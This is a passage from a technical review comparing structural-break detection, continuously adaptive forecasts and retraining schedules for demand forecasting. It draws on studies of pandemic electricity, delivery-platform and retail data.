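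A placebo test would settle whether the gains come from detecting breaks. It would give each area the same number of alarms, but on random dates, and restart the post-break sample at each alarm. If accuracy hardly changed, most of the gain would come from mixing long and short samples, which could be done on a fixed schedule. The larger LSTM gains after the pandemic began are harder to explain this way, but the network is retrained only once a month, so any method that brings in newer data could improve its forecasts substantially.

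FFUDS doesn't always perform best. After the pandemic began, ETS with detection had a slightly lower SMAPE than the expert version, at 99.0, but its RMSE and cost were both almost 3% higher. In the pandemic year, the lasso version's SMAPE was 6% lower than the expert version's and its cost was 3% lower, but its RMSE was 1% higher. These differences are small enough that the ranking depends on the loss function.

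The published tables give averages over areas without standard errors. Averaging over 294 areas reduces noise, but a lockdown or national holiday affects many areas at once, so they provide much less evidence than 294 independent tests would. Both datasets also cover only one pandemic. The team that designed FFUDS ran both tests, which is normal for a new method, but independent confirmation would still be useful.

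### Other demand studies from the pandemic

Other studies of demand in this period do not compare the same model with and without break detection. Several use break dates that a live system would not have had. *Non-Stationary Time Series Model for Station Based Subway Ridership During Covid-19 Pandemic* (2022) models passenger numbers at New York stations, finds the change points from the complete series, and leaves online detection to future research. Katz presets the break in Airbnb bookings at March 2020, including in a model of how long guests stay. Stays of 28 nights or more made up about 1.5% of bookings before the pandemic. Their share changed clearly in North America, Latin America and the region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but hardly changed in the Asia-Pacific region, where a single worldwide break date would have been misleading.

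A forecast without a break detector can fail badly, as hospital data show. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) covers four emergency departments with a combined total of about 250,000 visits a year. The study used four versions of triple exponential smoothing, which keeps updating its estimates of level, trend and seasonal pattern. The average error rose from 3.9% in the 23 months before the pandemic to 15.2% during it. The data were monthly, so the method had only one new observation a month with which to adjust to the change. A platform with 15 counts a day can recover much sooner.

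*Switching Scheme* (2020) is the closest match in subject. It compares several drift detectors on taxi demand in New York and finds that models without updates lose accuracy over time, but it deals mainly with incremental drift rather than sudden collapse. The retail study by Huang and colleagues predates the pandemic. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tests models that adapt continuously.

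Gains can be much larger when the unadjusted model is never re-estimated. Huang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Learning from Yesterday's Error*, trained neural networks on bike and taxi demand from 2019 and ran them on the first half of 2020. They then corrected each day's forecasts with a smoothed average of past errors, without using an alarm to detect breaks. The correction reduced the mean absolute error by 42% for one network's forecasts of New York taxi demand, but by only about 1% for another's forecasts of Toronto bike demand. Much of the 42% reduction may come from using any data from 2020, which Stuart's unadjusted SARIMA and ETS models did every night.

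## Can a forecast that adapts continuously do without break detection?

A forecast that gives recent observations more weight recovers from a break even if nobody detects it. It is also noisier in stable periods, because it discounts old data that are still useful. In the main comparison on economic data, several such methods beat a scheme that waited for an alarm. But on French electricity data from the 2020 lockdown, an adaptive forecast recovered much faster when the forecasters also entered the date of the break.

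### How the adaptive methods work

A rolling window uses only the latest m observations. If the forecast f is their mean, each new observation y replaces the oldest one:

f_new = f + (y − y_oldest)/m

For a mean, exponential weighting is the exponential smoothing described earlier:

f_new = f + α(y − f)

In a regression, the forecaster minimises a sum of squared errors in which older errors count for less.

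A simple average of the forecasts from all possible windows also gives more weight to recent data, because the latest observation is in every window and the oldest is in only one. This method doesn't require choosing a window length or smoothing rate.

Intercept correction works without an alarm if it always uses the average error over the last λ observations.

The table applies these rules to a jump from 100 to 130 parcels after 100 stable counts. The second column gives the forecast's variance when demand is stable, as a percentage of the variance of a single count.

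| Method | Extra squared error in calm periods | Parcels too low after 10 new counts | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all data | 0.9% | 27 | 20 |
| Rolling window, 20 counts | 5.0% | 15 | 0 |
| Rolling window, 60 counts | 1.7% | 25 | 5 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.05 | 2.6% | 18 | 2 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.2 | 11.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Average over all windows | 1.8% | 21 | 9 |
| Fixed forecast of 100 plus mean of last 16 errors | 6.3% | 11 | 0 |

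Averaging over windows protects against breaks, and its noise is only about twice that of the full mean. But it adapts more slowly as the history grows. With 1,000 old counts instead of 100, the forecast would still be 28 parcels too low after ten new counts. A platform with years of hourly data would have to cap the longest window.

### Kalman filtering

A Kalman filter treats the coefficients of a regression as quantities that drift a little at every step. It stores the current estimates θ and a matrix P that describes their uncertainty. When demand y arrives with predictors x, the filter updates both:

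K = P·x / (x′P·x + σ²)

θ_new = θ + K·(y − θ′x)

P_new = P − K·x′P + Q

The term in brackets in the second line is the latest forecast error, and the gain K determines how far each coefficient moves in response. The forecaster sets σ², the variance of the noise in demand, and Q, the variance of the drift in the coefficients. If Q is zero, the coefficients are constant, the gain shrinks as data accumulate, and the filter reacts more and more slowly. A larger Q keeps the gain higher but makes the coefficients noisier in calm periods.

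If the model contains only a level, the filter converges to exponential smoothing. When Q is 5% of σ², the gain converges to 0.2.

The filter can also use an alarm. Suppose the forecaster knows that a break has just occurred and adds σ² to P once. The gain on the next count rises from 0.2 to 0.56, then falls to 0.38 and 0.30. After three counts, a forecast that began 30 parcels too low is only 6 too low, compared with 15 under the constant gain. If the alarm is false, the higher gains add more random error to the forecast.

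### Monitoring against adaptive forecasts

Eklund and colleagues compared adaptive methods with their own alarm-based scheme, which monitors the data with a widening boundary and uses the full-sample forecast until an alarm. The scheme then waits a few observations (five in the simulations) and shifts weight to the post-break forecast in equal steps. A parameter f, either 20 or 60, sets how long this shift takes.

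In the single-break simulations, the break comes at observation 110, and a first-order autoregression produces forecasts from observation 100 to 150. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the full-sample forecast when only the intercept changes. If the random errors have a variance of 1, as in another experiment in the paper, the intercept shifts are in standard deviations of those errors.

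| Method | No break | Shift of 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, f = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Monitoring, f = 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window, 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Rolling window, 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Average over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Exponential, rate 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
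| Exponential, average of rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Monitoring never did worse than the full sample in any single-break setting, but it never cut the error by more than about a fifth. The gap between monitoring and the 20-observation window was even larger for a break in persistence. When the autoregressive coefficient rose from −0.6 to 0.8, the window cut the error by 52% and monitoring cut it by 8%. Without a break, the window raised the error by between 8% and 12%.

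Monitoring has little time to help in this design. Suppose the alarm comes 15 observations after the break. Over the 40 or so forecasts between the break and the end of the test, the post-break forecast then gets only about a quarter of the weight on average with f = 20, and less than a tenth with f = 60. Dating the break at the alarm also leaves those 15 observations out of the post-break sample. A system that dated the break more accurately and switched sooner could gain more, but it would also lose more after a false alarm.

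Eklund and colleagues left monitoring out of their simulations with recurring breaks because the monitoring scheme assumes only one break. In one of these simulations, each break moves the level up or down from its current value by up to one standard deviation. With a break every ten observations on average, the fast exponential forecast cut the error by 62%, the 20-observation window by 59% and averaging over windows by 40%.

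Frequent breaks can also favor a long memory. In another simulation, every break draws a new intercept from the same range, −2 to 2, so the series keeps returning to similar levels. The 20-observation window cut the error by 16% when breaks came every 100 observations on average, but raised it by 4% when they came every ten, because the window usually mixed two or more regimes and the long-run average predicted the next one better. A platform would face a similar pattern if demand switched back and forth between term-time and holiday levels.

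### The same methods on economic data

Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series, again with first-order autoregressions. A retrospective test found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones. The table gives the average error relative to the full-sample forecast.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
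| Monitoring, 40 quarters | 0.978 | 0.972 | 1.011 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Rolling window, 40 quarters | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.033 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| Average over windows | 0.918 | 0.903 | 1.032 | 0.987 | 0.952 |
| Exponential, rate 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.043 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Exponential, average of three rates | 1.054 | 1.029 | 1.221 | 1.145 | 1.307 |

In the UK, averaging over windows cut the error by 8% to 10%, while monitoring cut it by 2% to 3%. For 2000–08, averaging was significantly better than the full sample for 22 series and monitoring for 12, and each was significantly worse for one. Monitoring's median relative error was 1.000 in all five periods, so for many series it probably never raised an alarm.

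Adapting made forecasts less accurate in the US results for 1975–86, when there was little to adapt to. Averaging over windows raised the error by 3% and was significantly worse for 12 series and better for none. Monitoring raised the error by 1%.

Eklund and colleagues call monitoring conservative because it rarely leads to large errors. For the UK in 1992–99, its worst result was 5% above the full-sample error, compared with 27% for averaging over windows and 53% for the rolling window. But in the last US period, monitoring with the 40-quarter setting raised the error for one series by 62%. The 60-quarter setting did not raise it by more than 11% in any period.

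They conclude that the small gains make monitoring hard to recommend. This conclusion applies less strongly to delivery platforms. A detector that needs ten observations takes two and a half years on quarterly data but less than a day on hourly parcel counts, so a platform can use the post-break forecast for far more of each regime.

### Models that estimate the chance of a break

Some forecasters build breaks into the model and estimate their dates, their sizes and the chance of another. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) tested such models on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. About three quarters of the series had at least one break. The models used for comparison included rolling windows of three to ten years and autoregressions that used all past data.

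No single method was consistently the most accurate. By root mean squared error one quarter ahead, the break group produced the best forecast for 85% of the quarterly series. However, that group includes models whose coefficients change a little every period, much as in a Kalman filter, and these account for ten of the 33 series where the group did best. The margins were also small, mostly below 5%, and the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The percentages compare the best model in each group, which a forecaster could only have identified afterwards.

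The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored each model's whole predicted distribution by the probability density it had assigned to the actual outcome. Models without breaks, mostly those using rolling windows, then did best for roughly 80% of the quarterly series and at least 95% of the monthly ones. The researchers suggest that models with and without breaks predicted similar central values but different amounts of uncertainty. That difference would matter to a platform that books extra couriers for busy evenings.

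Forecasters can also use the evidence for a break without relying on a single date. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, average the post-break forecasts over all dates in a confidence set, meaning the dates that the data do not rule out. Larger breaks leave fewer plausible dates, so the method ranges from something like averaging over windows when the break is small to nearly a single post-break forecast when it is large. It typically performed well in their simulations and on US productivity growth.

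### French electricity in the 2020 lockdown

The best evidence about demand comes from electricity. Obst and colleagues forecast half-hourly consumption in France with an additive model, which sums separate effects for the calendar, temperature, yesterday's load and last week's load. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and then froze the shapes of the effects. The adaptive versions only rescaled each effect, so they updated about ten coefficients. The tests used observed temperatures, so the errors are smaller than those of a live forecast.

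The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the average of the absolute error divided by the actual load.

| Forecast | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Original model plus a model of its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Exponentially weighted least squares | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
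| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Constant coefficients, break date supplied | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Drifting coefficients, break date supplied | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

Before the lockdown, the filter with drifting coefficients was slightly more accurate than the original model, probably because the effects were already changing a little. In the first month of lockdown, its error was about a quarter lower than the original model's.

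The break date helped at least as much. Obst and colleagues included it by sharply raising the uncertainty of all coefficients on the first day of the lockdown. This cut the drifting filter's error by another quarter in the first month and by 14% in the following weeks. A version whose coefficients changed only at the break was about as accurate, so drift added almost nothing once the date was included. That version works much like a system that re-estimates after an alarm.

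Obst and colleagues chose the break date themselves, so their test shows the value of perfect detection. This is realistic for a lockdown, since a grid operator knows when the government closes the shops. If a break were unannounced, the date would have to come from a detector, which would identify it late and sometimes get it wrong.

Neither approach could help much on the first day, but data from Italy could. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers measured how the Italian model's coefficients had changed and applied the same changes to the French model. Over the first two days, this forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the drifting filter with the break date and 3,005 for the original model. The forecast based on Italy soon became less accurate, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

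Another useful forecast treated every day as a Saturday, since factories and offices were closed. It was poor on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it was too low when the others were too high. Adding it to a combination that updated its weights according to recent performance reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, the lowest of all.

### A forecasting competition ten months later

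*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports on a live test of adaptation. Teams forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed city for 30 days in January and February 2021, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The organisers ran the contest that spring and released the actual loads day by day. All twenty teams that finished used the latest days to update or retrain their models.

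The benchmark repeated the load from the latest complete day of the same type. Only nine teams beat it significantly. The top five had mean absolute errors 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's, and the next four improved on it by 10% or less. Three of the top four teams combined several models with weights that changed over time. Ziel (2022) describes one of these combinations, which placed third, in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting*.

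The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, published a more detailed comparison in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021). They trained four models on data up to the start of 2020 and adapted each in several ways. The table gives mean absolute errors in megawatts, for a city with an average load of 1,100 MW. All versions include a correction based on recent errors.

| Adaptation | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
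|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter with drift estimated before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Same filter plus a break on 1 March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Kalman filter with drift chosen from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Filter that estimates the drift as it runs | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Adaptation cut the error of the linear regression and the additive model by up to about half, but the autoregression gained almost nothing because it already relied on recent loads. Supplying the break date helped three of the four models, but a faster drift helped the linear regression and the additive model more than the date did. By early 2021 the break was over ten months old and behavior had kept changing, so the date had become much less useful.

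The faster drift had an unfair advantage, since de Vilmarest and Goude chose it using data recorded during the pandemic, and they note that it was not the best choice on earlier data. The filter in the last row avoids this problem by estimating the amount of drift too, raising it when the errors suggest that the coefficients are changing faster. It therefore responds to signs of change, as a detector would, but doesn't raise an alarm. Its results were within 0.3 megawatts of the fast filter's in every column.

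Human intervention made the winning forecasts worse. During the contest, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their combination of models in response to the latest results. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept their first strategy. The runner-up's error was 11.85, according to the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*.

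### Grocery sales

The retail study by Huang and colleagues covers gradual changes, such as shoppers becoming more sensitive to prices. They forecast weekly sales up to eight weeks ahead, using a regression on prices and promotions, including those of competing products. They refitted the regression at 18 dates, each time to the latest 160 weeks. Their two remedies were an intercept correction based on the last 16 errors and an average of the forecasts from ten estimation windows.

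A Chow test checked up to 152 possible break dates in each window, and the study applied each remedy only if at least one p-value fell below 0.001. The test found a break in over 99% of cases, so the study hardly differs from one that always applies the remedies.

The gains were small. The study's main accuracy measure divides each product's average absolute error by its average week-to-week change in sales. One week ahead, the intercept correction lowered this measure by about 1% and window averaging by 0.3%. Over one to eight weeks, the gains were 0.3% and 0.2%. Without either remedy, the regression already beats a simple industry method by 10.8%, which is nearly all of the roughly 11% improvement the paper reports over that method.

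Window averaging had little chance to make a difference, because the shortest of the ten windows still contained 142 weeks. Intercept correction lowered the main measure by 1% in weeks without a promotion but raised it by almost 2% in promotion weeks, probably because past promotions had distorted the average error. Its effect also varied by product category, from a 5% improvement for milk to a 5% deterioration for hot dogs. A retailer could apply the correction only in weeks without a promotion. When Huang and colleagues tested that rule on 1,605 products from other stores, it lowered the measure by about 1% overall.

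### Pretrained models

Pretrained forecasting models might adapt without an alarm or re-estimation. A developer trains such a model once on a large collection of series. The user then supplies the recent history of a new series, called the context, and the model forecasts from it without changing its parameters. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces one such model, reports that on public benchmarks the best of them now beat models tuned to the individual task. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three pretrained models had lower overall losses on the GIFT-Eval benchmark than all the statistical methods and neural networks listed for comparison.

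Researchers describe how time series foundation models handle change in seemingly opposite ways. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that they are most useful when conditions change quickly, since the user need not wait for new data or retraining. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) calls them non-adaptive because their parameters stay fixed after deployment. Both descriptions can be right, because the forecast changes with the context even though the model keeps using the context in the same way.

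How fast such a model follows a jump depends on its design and training data. Many neural forecasters use instance normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the context before the network makes its forecast and adds it back afterwards. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists this technique among the remedies for changing data. Suppose the context holds a week of hourly counts, 95 at the old level of 100 and ten at the new level of 130. Its mean is 102.9, so the network must add about 27 parcels to reach the new level. It will do so only if it learned in training that such jumps tend to last. Once the old counts have left the context, the normalised input no longer contains the jump. The length of the context therefore limits how long a break can harm the forecasts, as the length of a rolling window does.

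*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found in experiments that accuracy without further training depended heavily on how closely the pretraining data resembled the new series. A model pretrained on data with few lasting jumps might treat the first ten high counts as outliers.

Benchmark scores cannot show whether continuous adaptation can replace break detection, because they average over many series and dates, most of them far from any break. Direct tests on level shifts are hard to find. A suitable test would follow the simulation by Sprangers and colleagues, which compared forecasts for pairs of series that were identical except for one shift. Varying the time since the shift would show how many new observations a pretrained model needs to adjust to the new level.

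Work on online adaptation gives indirect evidence on this question. *Lightweight Online Adaption* adds a small component that learns from each new forecast error while the large model stays fixed. This improved the forecasts of several pretrained models on standard datasets, so the models had left some predictable error when they relied on context alone. Breaks may not have caused that error, since a model can also misjudge a stable series. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) reports that models with a particular kind of pretraining adapted to changes without parameter updates.

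Updating a pretrained model can make it react to noise. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) identifies this as the central trade-off in online adaptation and suggests adding detectors of regime changes to control the updates. Evidence is mixed on fine-tuning, or training the model further on the user's own data. It consistently improved accuracy in the experiments in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026), but *How Foundational are Foundation Models* found that accuracy can fall if fine-tuning goes on too long.

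### Large jumps, small jumps and drift

A rough calculation shows when break detection should forecast better than continuous smoothing. Suppose hourly counts have a standard deviation of 20 and their mean jumps by 30 parcels every 1,000 counts, or about every ten weeks. The best constant rate for exponential smoothing is then about 0.05, and the extra squared error averages 5% of the noise variance. A CUSUM with a threshold of 7.2 detects such a jump after about eight counts. If the forecaster dates the break correctly and then uses the post-break mean, the extra error is about 3%, including the error from occasional false alarms. For jumps of 60 parcels, the figures are 10% for smoothing and 4% for the detector. Detection is therefore better when breaks are rare and large, because a constant smoothing rate adapts too slowly after a break and makes the forecast too noisy for the rest of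 the regime.

Now suppose the mean jumps by only ten parcels, up or down at random, every 100 counts. Exponential smoothing again has about 5% extra error. The detector needs 70 counts on average to find a jump of this size, which leaves only about 30 before the next jump, and the forecast that relies on it has roughly 20% extra error. Lowering the detection threshold would find the jumps sooner but produce many more false alarms.

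Gradual drift also favors continuous adaptation, because there is no single break date to find. If demand rises by 0.2 parcels with every count, exponential smoothing with a rate of 0.05 stays four parcels behind. A post-break mean falls further behind with every count and is ten parcels too low after 100 counts. The detector will eventually raise an alarm and restart the mean, but the same error builds up again. A trend term would remove most of the lag from either forecast, as long as the drift stayed steady.

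## Is retraining on an alarm better than retraining on a fixed schedule?

A platform can retrain its models on fixed dates or when a monitor raises an alarm. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls the first periodic and the second informed retraining. In the main test on delivery demand, conducted in London, retraining on alarms gave more accurate forecasts than retraining every six months but less accurate ones than retraining daily. The test did not include a weekly schedule, which would have retrained the models about as often as the alarms did. For retail sales, schedules ranging from weekly to yearly give almost the same accuracy, so alarms have little room to improve it.

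### How the London system works

The Machine Learning Monitoring Agent (MLMA) of Hu and colleagues forecasts the next day's 60 quarter-hourly counts in each of 32 London boroughs. Each borough has its own random forest with 86 predictors, including demand in every borough a day and a week earlier. Every night, the system takes these steps for each borough:

1. Calculate the squared errors of the day's 60 forecasts.
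2. Compare their mean with the mean of a reference set of past losses, using a two-sided t-test at the 5% level.
3. If the means do not differ significantly, keep the model and add the new losses to the reference set.
4. If they do, alert an engineer, who decides whether to retrain the model on the latest 180 days. After a retraining, the day's 60 losses become the new reference set.

The test statistic is

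t = (new mean − reference mean) / √(s₁²/60 + s₀²/n)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the new and the reference losses and n is the number of reference losses. Suppose the reference set holds ten days, or 600 losses, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8. If today's losses average 7 with a standard deviation of 10, t is 2.25. That exceeds the critical value of about 2, so the engineer gets an alert.

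If the engineer decides against retraining, the published algorithm still adds the day's losses to the reference set, so a second bad day looks slightly more normal than the first.

For the test, Hu and colleagues replaced the engineer's judgement with a rule. After an alert, they retrained the model only if the average loss exceeded a limit based on two standard deviations of the SMAPE in the initial sample. They also retrained it on the holidays and other event dates listed in the first section.

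### Accuracy and cost in London

The forecasts cover the 582 days from 28 August 2019 to 31 March 2021. The table gives the average SMAPE across the 32 boroughs and their combined costs in US dollars.

| Strategy | SMAPE | Engineer's hours a month | Labour cost a month | Computing cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain daily | 22.96 | 49 | 3,173 | 1,114 |
| MLMA | 25.36 | 12 | 775 | 207 |
| Last week's value | 28.28 | 0 | 0 | under 10 |
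| Retrain above a fixed SMAPE of 30 | 28.63 | 13 | 856 | 230 |
| Retrain every six months | 30.48 | 0.25 | 16 | under 10 |
| Never retrain | 42.38 | 0.08 | 5 | under 10 |

A forest model that was never retrained did far worse than repeating last week's demand. One retrained every six months also did worse, but by a smaller margin. These results suggest that a company that can't maintain its model would get better forecasts by repeating last week's demand.

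The fixed threshold did worse than MLMA even though it caused more retrainings. If each retraining takes four minutes of an engineer's time, the labour costs imply about 118 retrainings per borough for the threshold and 107 for MLMA. The chart of MLMA's retrainings centres on about 80, and the scheduled event dates may account for the difference. One threshold can't suit every borough. In Tower Hamlets, where MLMA's SMAPE was 18.4, errors could grow by more than half before they triggered retraining, and the threshold's SMAPE was 25.7. In Sutton, where the SMAPE is normally above 30, the threshold triggered retraining almost constantly and had a lower SMAPE than MLMA (32.9 against 34.2). It also beat MLMA in Islington, City of London and Richmond, which are similarly hard to forecast.

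Hu and colleagues rule out daily retraining as too expensive for a platform, but their own figures make this doubtful for London. Training a forest takes about 3.5 minutes, so one rented machine could retrain all 32 boroughs in less than two hours a night. They estimate that labour costs 34 times as much as computing, because they assume an engineer spends three minutes checking each retrained model. If software did those checks, daily retraining would cost about $93 a month. Even with 1,000 areas, seven such machines could finish during a nine-hour night. MLMA also needs spare capacity, since from August 2020 it often retrained more than 20 boroughs on the same night.

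Daily retraining may be worthwhile even with manual checks. It costs about $2.50 (roughly £2) more per borough per day than MLMA. Under Stuart's cost function, each parcel the forecast is short costs £1.14, so daily retraining pays for itself if it prevents a shortfall of about two parcels a day.

### What sets off the alarms

About 80 retrainings in 582 days is roughly one a week. Even if nothing changed in that time, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 29 alarms.

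The true false-alarm rate is higher than 5%. Hu and colleagues simulated stable streams of 10,000 to 100,000 normally distributed observations, in batches of 10 to 100, and the test raised a false alarm on 6.7% to 7.2% of batches. For a skewed distribution, the rate was 7.1% to 7.4%. Most of the excess comes from the resets. After a false alarm, the reference set contains only one unusual day, so if the next day is ordinary, it has about a one-in-three chance of setting off another alarm. At a rate of 7%, a stable borough would have 41 false alarms over the test period.

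Real losses are also dependent, and the description of the simulation includes no dependence. The t-test assumes that the day's 60 losses are independent, so even a correlation of 0.02 between each pair raises the false-alarm rate to 18%, or 107 false alarms in 582 days.

Differences between days of the week may cause further alarms. Squared errors tend to be larger on busy days such as Fridays and Saturdays. If the system resets its reference set on a Monday, it can compare Friday's losses only with those from a few quiet days. Some of the roughly weekly retraining could therefore reflect the weekly cycle.

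An earlier version of the system, by Rombouts and Wilms, helps separate the effect of the test from that of the engineer's rule. It used the same boroughs, forests and dates, but retrained after every alarm and had no event dates. The table combines its results with those for MLMA.

| Retraining rule | Retrainings per borough | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 42.38 |
| Every six months | 3 | 30.48 |
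| PELT on the daily losses | 8 to 21 | 27.14 |
| Equal-means test at 1% | 72 | 25.34 |
| MLMA: test at 5%, engineer's rule, event dates | about 80 | 25.36 |
| Equal-means test at 5% | 123 | 24.96 |
| Every day | 582 | 22.96 |

The engineer's rule and the event dates appear to have added nothing. A platform could have had the same accuracy with about as many retrainings by setting the test at 1% and leaving out the engineer. But the simulated rule is a poor substitute for a real engineer, who might know that a large restaurant chain is about to join the platform.

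Accuracy improves almost in step with the number of retrainings, whatever triggers them. Rombouts and Wilms attribute PELT's weaker result to its finding fewer breaks. False alarms may therefore have helped by keeping the forests up to date. An unnecessary retraining on a 180-day sample wastes a few minutes but does little harm to the forecast, unlike a restart on a handful of selected post-break counts.

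To test whether the timing of the alarms matters, one would have to compare retraining on alarms with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings. A weekly schedule would have produced 83 retrainings. If SMAPE rises with the logarithm of the interval between retrainings, interpolating between the daily and six-monthly results gives about 25.8 for a weekly schedule, compared with 25.4 for MLMA. That assumption is arbitrary and the gap is small, so the London test can't show that alarms are better than a sensible schedule.

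The reset creates another problem after a real break. On the first night, only one of the 180 days in the new training sample comes from the new regime. A forest can make some use of that day, because its trees can split on the trend variable and treat the latest observations separately, but a linear regression would hardly change. If the forecasts remain poor, the high losses become the reference, and further high losses don't trigger an alarm. The next alarm may come only when last week's counts start to reflect the break and the losses fall, which is a good reason to keep the test two-sided. A simpler remedy is to retrain every night for a week after each alarm.

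### Retail forecasts that barely need retraining

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, question the common practice of updating a model at every review. They studied two large sets of monthly and daily series, mainly with exponential smoothing, and argue that frequent updates may make no practical difference to accuracy while adding computing costs and making forecasts less stable. Unstable forecasts keep changing for the same future date, which is a problem for a supplier who has already ordered stock.

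Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, extended the question to global models, which learn one set of parameters from all series together. He trained five conventional machine-learning methods and five neural networks on two retail datasets. He used 28,298 series from the M5 data, which contain daily sales of products in individual Walmart stores. The VN1 data contain 15,053 weekly series, mostly from online sellers. Two of the ten models ran only on VN1, the smaller set.

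Each model forecast a full year, 28 days ahead for M5 and 13 weeks ahead for VN1. Zanotti retrained it at intervals from one week to a year, using all the data available at that point, and kept the existing model for forecasts between retrainings. He measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, scaled by the size of past changes in each series.

On M5, the retraining interval made almost no difference to accuracy, and the mean ranks of the ten schedules did not differ significantly. On VN1, retraining less often than once a week improved the forecasts significantly. Models that were never retrained usually lost less than 5% in accuracy. Averaged over the models, the best interval for a typical series was three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1.

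Forecasts of the range of possible demand, which help retailers decide how much spare stock to hold, needed somewhat more frequent retraining. For M5, their accuracy fell steadily as the time between retrainings grew, although by no more than about 6%. The best intervals were about two weeks for M5 and four for VN1.

Moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%. For a retailer the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that weekly retraining on daily data costs about $750,000 and a single training about $250,000. The relative saving is large, but it would not justify much worse forecasts at a company that size.

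A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), finds that less frequent retraining also keeps forecasts stable. It concludes that global models tolerate long intervals between retraining better than local models, which each learn from one series.

For local models on monthly data, the interval hardly matters either. Katz compared policies for choosing a new form of exponential smoothing, such as one with or without a trend, on the 47,982 series mentioned earlier. Fixed schedules came within a quarter of a percent of the accuracy of choosing every month. Keeping the form and updating only the parameters reduced accuracy by 0.87% and used 6% of the computing time. Policies that changed the form whenever another looked even slightly better lost up to 3.4% in accuracy. The best alarm-based policies came close to the schedules that used little computing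 time but did not beat them.

### Why London is different

The most obvious difference is how stable demand was. Zanotti attributes his results to the lack of strong trends and drifts in the two datasets, and warns that the results may not hold elsewhere. In London, demand collapsed for several weeks and then multiplied in some boroughs. In experiments with artificial breaks, Katz also finds that the best retraining frequency depends on the regime.

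The studies also cover different retraining intervals. Zanotti calls weekly retraining on M5 "continuous" and tested nothing shorter, whereas much of the gain in London came from retraining daily instead of roughly weekly. His results therefore don't contradict that gain, but they do contrast with the 33% loss in London from waiting six months to retrain, relative to retraining daily.

A global model gains less from each new week of data. The M5 series are at least two years long, so a week adds less than 1% to the history, and a change in one product's sales barely affects parameters shared by 28,298 series. The London forests fall between the two types because each borough has its own model, but that model also uses demand from all the other boroughs.

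Many models also adapt without retraining. Exponential smoothing updates its level after every observation, even if its parameters stay fixed for a year. Zanotti's machine-learning models use recent sales and rolling averages as inputs. The London forests use past demand as well, but a forest forecasts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value higher than any in that data. This is a serious handicap when demand multiplies, but it doesn't fully explain why the forests lost accuracy when retrained less often. The lasso regression that Rombouts and Wilms tested has no such limit, and it lost almost as much accuracy when they retrained it every six months instead of daily, with its SMAPE rising from 24.1 to 31.5.

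Data frequency matters because it determines how much a model can learn in a given time. In a week, a London borough produces 420 new counts and a VN1 product produces one. Daily sales of one product in one store are also mostly noise, with many zeros, so small improvements in the model are hard to see.

### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

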